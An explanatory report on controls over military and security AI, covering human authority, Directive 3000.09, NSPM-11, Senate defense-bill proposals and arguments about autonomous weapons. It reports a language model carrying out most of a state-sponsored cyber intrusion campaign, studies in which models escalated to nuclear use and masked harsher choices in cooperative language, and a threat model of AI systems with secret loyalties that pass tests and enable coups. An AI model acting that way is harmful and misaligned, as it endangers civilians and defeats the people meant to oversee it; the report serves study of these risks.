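# Controls on high-risk AI in security and military use: human authority, dual validation, audits, sunset clauses and kill switches

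## High-risk AI in security, and the rules that now apply

High-risk AI in security and military use is software whose errors or misuse can kill people, widen a war or deprive someone of their liberty. Armed forces use AI to find targets and guide weapons, intelligence services use it to break into networks, and police use it to watch streets and sort suspects. Some controls on these systems are in force and others exist only on paper. A person may have to approve each use of force, or two separate checks may have to agree before anyone acts on the software's output (dual validation). Auditors who do not run a system can examine it against a stated standard. A sunset clause ends a legal permission on a set date unless someone renews it. A kill switch lets an authorised party stop a system that is already running.

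The best-documented rules are American. They come from the president, Congress and the Pentagon (the US defense department, which has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025). As of early December 2026, Congress's annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 had not become law.

### Five uses

Software that recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person is a decision-support system. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, trained image-recognition software to pick out objects of military interest in drone footage. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that such algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Staff checked the software's suggestions, and the software did not fire any weapons itself.

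Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. The Harpy, an Israeli drone in service for decades, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives into the source without anyone approving that particular target.

The Pentagon wants far more autonomous systems. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, described a programme to field thousands of cheap drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a plan to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

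AI may do most of the work in a cyber operation. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's model, Claude, to target about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People intervened at perhaps four to six decision points per target.

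Police in Xinjiang, in western China, used a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag residents for investigation. It combined data from checkpoints, phones and officials' visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door.

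Nuclear warning and command is the oldest of the five, and its best-known example predates modern AI. The Soviet system Perimeter, on duty from 1985, used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear attack. If leaders had switched it on in a crisis, and it detected nuclear blasts and lost contact with the high command, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts that Perimeter's designers had considered a version with no officers.

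### Misuse, loss of control and the loop

Misuse is harm that a user intends or orders. The Xinjiang platform worked as its owners wished, and the people it flagged suffered as a result. Loss of control occurs when a system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. This can happen even if the system has no intelligence or purpose of its own. In October 2007, a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun began firing out of its crew's control during a South African exercise and killed nine soldiers. Officials later blamed a mechanical fault.

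A control that works against one of these dangers may do nothing about the other. An off switch would have saved lives at that exercise if the gun crew had had one, but giving one to Xinjiang's police would not protect anyone there. Audits and expiring permissions can restrain an official who wants to abuse a system, because they let someone else make a decision, but they are far too slow to stop a gun. The Claude campaign is harder to classify because the attackers were in control and misusing the model, while the company that made it had lost any say over the model's actions until it noticed the attackers and cut them off.

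A person's role in these systems is usually described by their position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts.

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each action, as the staff did with the Maven suggestions.
- **On the loop:** a person watches and can intervene. Sailors hold this position with the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in automatic mode detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself.
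- **Out of the loop:** no person can intervene in time.

The boundary between the last two positions is gradual because it depends on how much time the operator has to act. A sailor who has ten seconds to press a button is on the loop, but the same sailor at the same console is out of the loop with only one second.

Human authority is a broader idea than any of these positions. It means that identifiable people decide whether to use force, can stop it, and are accountable for it. American policymakers and their critics disagree about whether a commander can hold that authority without approving each strike.

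### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, so the Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous even with a sailor at the console. The directive classes a missile that homes in on a target chosen by a pilot as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target.

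The central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase "has lacked a clear definition". The vagueness is at least partly deliberate. In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and argued that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

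The same paper explains why the standard does not require a human in the loop. In the American view, judgment over the use of force differs from manual control of the weapon. A commander who sends a Harpy-type drone against air defences exercises that judgment before launch, by deciding what kind of object it may attack, where and for how long, and by assessing whether civilians are likely to be near. Requiring a human in the loop can also be impractical, because a Phalanx that waited for approval of every shot would often fire too late, and a drone that needed a radio link to get approval would be useless once the enemy jammed the link.

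Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which a person must have enough knowledge, time and power to make the decision. Suppose the drone attacks a radar two hours after launch, and the enemy has moved the radar beside a hospital in that time. The commander's judgment may have been appropriate at launch, but the attack would not meet the stricter standard because nobody who knew about the hospital had control of the drone when it attacked.

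The directive does limit such a case. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Its makers must test it under realistic conditions, and its controls must show the operator what state it is in and how to switch it on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. The stated purpose of these rules is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", so the directive mainly guards against loss of control and does much less to stop a commander who means to do harm.

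The directive also covers only one of the five uses. It expressly excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Software that recommends targets, flags suspects or reads warning sensors is not a weapon system, so the rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to it, however heavily people rely on its output.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a basic disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy, so its leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

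### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

The memorandum also rescinded the previous administration's policy, National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the 2024 memorandum as establishing frameworks for AI governance and responsible use. A companion framework contained the detailed rules. It barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. For other high-impact uses, it set minimum practices, including a risk assessment, realistic testing and trained human overseers. The phrase "associated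 guidance" is broad enough to include that framework in the rescission.

In its place, NSPM-11 sets out four pillars. The first two, adoption and adaptation, direct agencies to remove barriers to deployment and bring in the most advanced commercial models without delay. The third, assurance, requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and bars vendors from holding the power to disable a system the military depends on. The fourth, accountability, forbids the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and leaves commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

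Under the definition of "controllability", someone must be able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a person on the loop. The definition does not require prior approval, and a correction made after the first strike would seem to satisfy it.

The text does not mention human judgment, the core of Directive 3000.09. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. The text does not order the Pentagon to abandon the "appropriate levels" standard. The revised directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and its drafters could meet that requirement whether they kept the old wording or weakened it.

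The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, and so whether the 2023 wording still stands. Other orders in the memorandum matter nearly as much for anyone trying to judge the new regime:

- a government-wide policy on AI in national security systems, due within the same 90 days
- a classified annex on sensitive matters, also due within 90 days
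- standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, due within 120 days, with publication only "where appropriate"

Critics see a loss of protection. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, charges that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The criticism has some force, because the old framework named forbidden practices, while the new accountability pillar mostly restates duties that agencies already had by law. The memorandum also ends with the standard disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a person under unlawful AI surveillance would have to sue on some other ground. In the administration's favour, the rule making named commanders responsible at every level is a real element of human authority. The order for common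 testing methods could also turn out stricter than what came before, though that depends on documents that may stay secret.

### The Senate's list of controls

Congress took up the same questions that month through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets policy and authorises most defense spending (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, the previous year's act had already required a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses and a steering committee of senior officials to shape policy on advanced AI.

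Several senators, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the spring and early summer of 2026. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly got a provision for this purpose into the defense bill. Most of the language came from another bill, by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it into the base text. The committee finished its draft on 10 June, five days after the president signed NSPM-11.

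The draft would allow autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorses them and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the Pentagon could not change that requirement on its own. It would also set out a fairly complete list of the controls a system needs before anyone can exercise that judgment.

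**Supervision.** Systems must be designed so that human operators can supervise them. A weapon can meet this requirement and still operate unsupervised most of the time, unless commanders also assign people to supervise it.

American legislation includes a kill switch requirement in broad terms. There must be a way to intervene in an engagement or end it, but the legislation doesn't specify who controls the switch, how fast it must work or what happens if the radio link is down.

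**Fail-safes.** The Senate text calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Engineers usually mean something stronger, a design that puts the system into a harmless state after a fault or lost connection without anyone acting. Handing control back to a person works only when someone is within reach and ready to take it. If an enemy has just jammed a drone's link, its operator can't take control, so only the automatic kind of fail-safe helps.

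Controllers must receive adequate data on what the system is doing. An operator who sees only a dot moving on a map cannot tell a correct attack from a mistaken one, and so cannot supervise the system effectively.

**Target records.** The system must keep records of its target selection data and logic. This requirement does more to guard against misuse than any other on the list, because it gives investigators evidence that does not depend on the memory or honesty of the people involved. The data are easy enough to store, but the logic may not be. A neural network produces its output through a vast number of small numerical steps, and a log of those steps would not give an investigator a readable reason for the choice of target.

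**Testing.** The bill would put the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing and evaluation. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their behaviour to fool the system. The bill would make the office's job harder, while the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its funding by two-thirds.

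The Pentagon would keep an **incident repository** with data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Civil aviation has long relied on such reports. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but people have to be willing to report them, which is less likely in an organisation that punishes errors.

The text would also require systems to comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is less specific than the rival Democratic bills about domestic surveillance, where the main worry is abuse by the operator, so it provides rather little protection there compared with its controls on weapons.

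How much of this will become law is unclear. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) reads both the House and Senate versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, which suggests some appetite for binding rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put robust protections into the final act.

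The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a later text, dated 8 December 2026. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a version that House and Senate negotiators have agreed on. Its titles on procurement and research cover autonomy only narrowly, for instance in a section on requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The absence of the Senate's framework from those titles is weak evidence that it was dropped, because the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) did not place it there either. The controls on the Senate's list remain proposals until they are enacted, except for those that Directive 3000.09 already imposes.

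### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive AI law of any large jurisdiction, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover police use. A face-recognition system used only by an army is therefore exempt, but if the army later lends it to the police, the act applies to that use. Each member state makes its own rules for weapons.

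Britain, which is outside the EU, works through policy much as the Pentagon does. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) commits the Ministry of Defence to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the ministry issued internal directions telling project teams how to apply its principles. The British phrase is as flexible as the American one, because how much a person must do depends on the context, which the ministry itself judges.

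### When each control acts

The controls are easiest to compare by when they take effect. Testing before deployment can catch a fault before it harms anyone, but it finds only the faults that testers thought to look for. Approval at the moment of decision takes time, but it can account for facts no tester foresaw, such as a radar beside a hospital. Controls during operation catch what testing and approval missed, provided someone can act quickly enough. A sunset clause forces the people who grant permissions to decide again, using what they have learned since. The incident repository doesn't belong to a single stage, because it carries lessons from one deployment into the tests for the next.

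| When it acts | Controls | Place in the American texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Testing, audits, senior review | Directive 3000.09; the Senate bill's test criteria; the test methods ordered by NSPM-11 |
| At the moment of decision | Human approval, dual validation | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with no duty to approve each strike; dual validation is not on the Senate's list |
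| During operation | Supervision, monitoring data, target records, fail-safes, kill switches | Most of the Senate's list; "controllability" in NSPM-11 |
| At a set date | Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews | A one-year limit on certain contract waivers under NSPM-11; a yearly review of Directive 3000.09, which ends nothing by itself |

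## Arguments for keeping humans in authority over force

People who ask for "human control" of weapons may want a person to approve each strike, to supervise the weapon with the power to stop it, or to be responsible for the result, regardless of what picked the target. A military can have one of these without the others. An officer can be held responsible for a strike that nobody approved, for example, and a tired operator's approval doesn't ensure that anyone will be held responsible. Many arguments for human control are good arguments for one of these but are used to demand another.

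### A hard case: the ship's gun

The Phalanx in automatic mode is a problem for the view that a person should approve every shot, because a navy that required this would sometimes lose a ship. The gun is a ship's last line of defence against missiles and has a range of roughly two kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at about 300 metres a second, crosses that distance in under seven seconds. A supersonic missile at 800 metres a second takes two and a half. In that time an operator would have to notice the track, decide that it is a missile and press a button, then repeat this for each further missile.

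Supervision works better, but mostly because of decisions made beforehand. The sailor at the console must react within the same few seconds in which the gun operates. The captain has much longer to decide when to switch automatic mode on and off, and to clear friendly aircraft out of the way.

Answering for the result is the easiest of the three to apply. In June 1996 the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both of its crew survived. Investigators faulted the gunnery officer for giving the order to fire too early, even though the gun had aimed itself.

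The Phalanx is also an easier case than an autonomous weapon that targets people in a city. Almost everything that flies straight at a warship at that speed is a missile, and destroying a missile kills nobody.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The phrase spread quickly, partly because it is hard to oppose. Writers have since tried to specify how much knowledge, time and power a person needs for their control to be meaningful.

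In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three elements of such control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon is properly designed and tested, and the people who run it are trained. A well-run Phalanx can meet all three conditions without anyone approving individual shots.

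*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the facts and moral reasons that would matter to the people who design and use it, so a drone would not strike if its target had moved beside a hospital. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their responsibility for its effects. A landmine can pass the tracing test, since the soldier who lays it knows what it does, but it fails the tracking test because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

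On either account, meaningful control is a measure of the quality of approval, supervision and accountability. For example, an approval is poor if the person giving it takes two seconds and cannot see the target.

### Law

The laws of war place three duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack when the facts change.

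The legal argument starts from the premise that carrying out legal duties on the use of force requires reading the situation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the value of destroying a bridge depends on a plan that may have changed that morning. Ramos adds a second premise, that software compares sensor data with statistical patterns and does not understand what it detects. If both premises hold, a person has to make the judgment.

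One objection is that the law requires attackers to comply but does not prescribe how. A weapon that reliably spared civilians would satisfy the rule of distinction even if it contained nothing resembling the concept of a civilian. People who do understand the situation also make terrible mistakes. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed Ramos to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

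Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that no set of training data can cover a battlefield where civilians come and go. They add that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that doing so may not be technically possible. The legal duties belong to states and commanders, who cannot hand them to a machine, so a commander may rely on a weapon only as far as they can foresee what it will do where they deploy it.

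This reply is persuasive for a crowded street but much less so for the open sea. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the ocean, where there is little to cause errors. The law therefore needs a human judgment that is still valid when the weapon strikes. That judgment may remain valid for an hour over empty water but be out of date within a minute in a town.

### Responsibility

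In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI has made no targeting error, and its orders were clear. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it, and argues in four steps.

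1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. We owe even our enemies that much respect.
2. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns will also make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not to blame, because the order to deploy influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
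4. The machine is not to blame, because blame only makes sense for something we could punish, and we cannot punish a thing that does not suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon at all would be unethical. The closest comparison is with child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders do not fully control, but are too young to be held responsible for them.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx, are like long-range artillery, where whoever gives the order to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. The argument applies to machines that choose their own targets in a much stronger sense than these weapons do.

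Sparrow also grants that human approval of each lethal decision would avoid the problem for a while, but doubts that it would last, because a weapon that waits for approval will tend to lose to one that does not. A fighter pilot may also have to rely on an AI that identifies other aircraft as friend or foe. If the AI is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot who trusted it. Decision-support systems already raise that problem, even with a person in the loop.

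Military lawyers object that the commander is accountable. According to Assaad and Dorsey, command responsibility persists however autonomous the weapon is. In criminal law, the term has the narrower meaning that a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. A machine cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would probably have to charge the commander over the decision to deploy it. That could work well against an officer who deployed a weapon knowing it was erratic.

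Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

Sparrow replies to the lawyers that holding officers responsible in this way punishes them for things they could not control. Their consent makes this less unfair, and navies have long held captains to account for accidents that happened while they slept. But agreeing in advance to take the blame is a poor substitute for guilt. If a general takes the blame for a massacre nobody could have foreseen, the victims' families see a named person resign, but a criminal court would struggle to find the intent or recklessness it needs to convict.

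*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the same journal, disputes the central idea of *Killer Robots* and argues that weapons of this kind are not wrong in principle. Either the machine really decides, and is therefore an agent that can bear responsibility, or it does not, and people are responsible. Sparrow's best answer is the child soldiers, who seem to occupy the middle ground that this dilemma rules out.

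The lawyers have the stronger argument about weapons that behave predictably, because a commander who can foresee what a weapon will do can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Sparrow's argument is strong against weapons whose behavior nobody can predict, and it gives armed forces a reason not to field them.

### Dignity

Some people would object to letting machines kill even if the machines hit only lawful targets and a person could always be held responsible. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people.

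The argument starts from the claim that killing a person, even lawfully, is a grave act, and that whoever does it must recognise the target as a human being whose life counts. A machine cannot do this, because it has no understanding of death and registers the person only as a pattern in its sensor data. Anyone it kills therefore suffers a wrong beyond death itself. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) defends a version of this argument centred on respect for enemy combatants.

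But war already involves a lot of killing at a distance. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference never sees its victims or contemplates their humanity. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow, argues that the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is an illusion. A further objection is that a soldier about to die may care very little whether the process understands mortality, while a civilian nearby will care a great deal about which weapon is more accurate.

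A defender of the dignity argument can answer that some accepted weapons should not be accepted. Sparrow had already written that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody decides who gets killed. With artillery, a person does decide to shell particular soldiers in a particular place. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone against a particular unit makes the same kind of decision. The order to launch is enough if dignity requires only a human decision somewhere behind the attack. Requiring someone to consider each victim individually would also rule out most shelling and bombing.

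The argument rests on a moral intuition that many, but not all, people share, and evidence is unlikely to settle it. It does support one useful distinction, between weapons that target people and weapons that target missiles or radars. The International Committee of the Red Cross made the same distinction in 2021, when it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack human beings.

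### Escalation

Automated forces can react to each other in seconds. Leaders need minutes or hours to find out what happened, rule out a mistake and decide whether to back down. If two automated forces meet in a crisis, they may exchange fire several times before either government knows that the first shot was an error.

There is a little direct evidence for this. In a RAND Corporation wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. A single game shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how likely it is.

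The best objection is that uncrewed forces may calm a crisis, because a government can lose a machine without having to avenge anyone. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that some 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But the example also supports human authority, because an automatic response would not have given Trump the hours he had to change his mind.

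#### What language models do in wargames

A larger body of research covers what happens when language models, the technology behind chatbots, make the decisions or advise on them. The worry is that leaders short of time will rely on software that chooses or recommends more aggressive action than they would.

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five AI models run imaginary countries, with options ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but some of the escalations were sudden and hard to predict.

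*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a human comparison by giving the same crisis game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. The game simulated a confrontation between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on only 9. The models had to simulate a team of players, and their choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described those players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which makes the models a poor substitute for a group of real officials.

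*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study that made headlines, tested three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

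Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit.

These numbers partly reflect the simulation's design. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points to a rule that Payne added to imitate the fog of war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and it could never become milder. This happened 46 times. Payne also reports that it caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, as GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action both times. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. In one, the rising power was told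 that its opportunity might not come again.

Panda and Reddie (2026) raise the more basic objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide data about models but tell us little about how a crisis between human leaders would go. They are not surprised that the models escalate, given the material the models learned from. The classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use the bomb to deter adversaries, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat.

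A much bigger test gave less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

Part of the contrast with Payne arises because Payne's study counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use. Real choices are not independent, so this is only an illustration of how a small rate per answer can become a large one over a long crisis.

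The more worrying result in Jensen and colleagues is that the models' answers were unstable. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

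Even the language a model reasons in can change whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed a win. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In a separate test that kept the prompt in English and changed only the instruction about which language to think in, launches fell from 93 to 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

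People also escalate, so models need to be compared with a human baseline. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with teams of students in four simulations, three of which had two rounds. In the second round, the students and every model took somewhat harsher actions, and agreement between models and students fell from 25–54 percent to 16–33 percent. The models still explained their choices in the language of stability and cooperation, so an officer who read only the explanations might have missed the change.

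These experiments give a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to start a war, because its answer can depend on a deadline, a translation or chance. They do not show that automated forces would start one, since none of them tested a weapon and most used invented crises and models that had not been specially prepared for the task.

### Power

Weapons that make no mistakes and stay under control are still dangerous if the person giving the orders is a criminal.

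Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If autonomous weapons and robots replace soldiers and are built to obey one leader, that leader no longer has to persuade anyone. Control of a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

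The law relies on the same check. An article in Lawfare discusses a hypothetical from the US Supreme Court case *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a team of Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president could be prosecuted. Fear of punishment, which an AI agent does not have, also gives them a reason to refuse.

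A sceptic can point out that soldiers often obey. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, other officers took over, and the killing went ahead. Machines might even do better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider whether a military robot should refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, warns that government AI agents may follow unlawful orders more readily than people do unless they are designed to obey the law. This implies that designers can choose whether to build agents that way.

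That is a serious objection, but it moves the problem to whoever writes the rules for refusing. Unlike a soldier's conscience, software could be changed on a head of state's order. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where someone builds a system to pass every test and later serve a hidden master. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Their report is about systems much more capable than any that existed when they wrote it, and they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup.

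The power argument implies that requiring a human in the loop is not enough to protect people from a tyrant, because one loyal officer could satisfy the rule by approving a thousand strikes. Protection depends on how many people's cooperation the ruler needs and how free those people are to refuse.

### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks people in this debate usually overestimate how ethically human soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them. Frightened, exhausted and grieving people commit war crimes. A robot has no fear or desire for revenge, and because it does not have to protect itself, it can wait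 to identify its target in situations where a soldier might shoot first.

Arkin also thinks machines may come to identify targets better than soldiers, because they can combine data from more sensors faster and do not distort new information, as people do, to fit what they already believe. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported a diving fighter. The ship's own system had recorded a climbing aircraft. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. Since neither robots nor soldiers will be perfect, the test would be whether the robot behaves better than soldiers do.

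The American government made a related case to the United Nations talks in 2018, in *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It argued that autonomy could help munitions disarm themselves if they miss and give commanders a better picture of where civilians are.

Speed is another argument against requiring human approval. The American government already objects that approval can come too late or be cut off by jamming, and Sparrow expects air combat to eventually leave too little time for a human to decide. Once one country fields weapons that can operate without a human, the others have a strong reason to follow. On this view, a state that insists on human approval of every strike risks defeat, and with it the ability to uphold its principles.

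If autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, the case for them is strong, and anyone who rejects them on principle has to explain why the additional deaths are justified. But no public trial has shown an autonomous weapon doing better than trained soldiers among civilians. Assaad and Dorsey point to reports from Gaza that Israeli targeting software, promoted as more precise, contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. That software recommended targets to people, so the reports count more against the speed and volume of its output than against autonomy itself.

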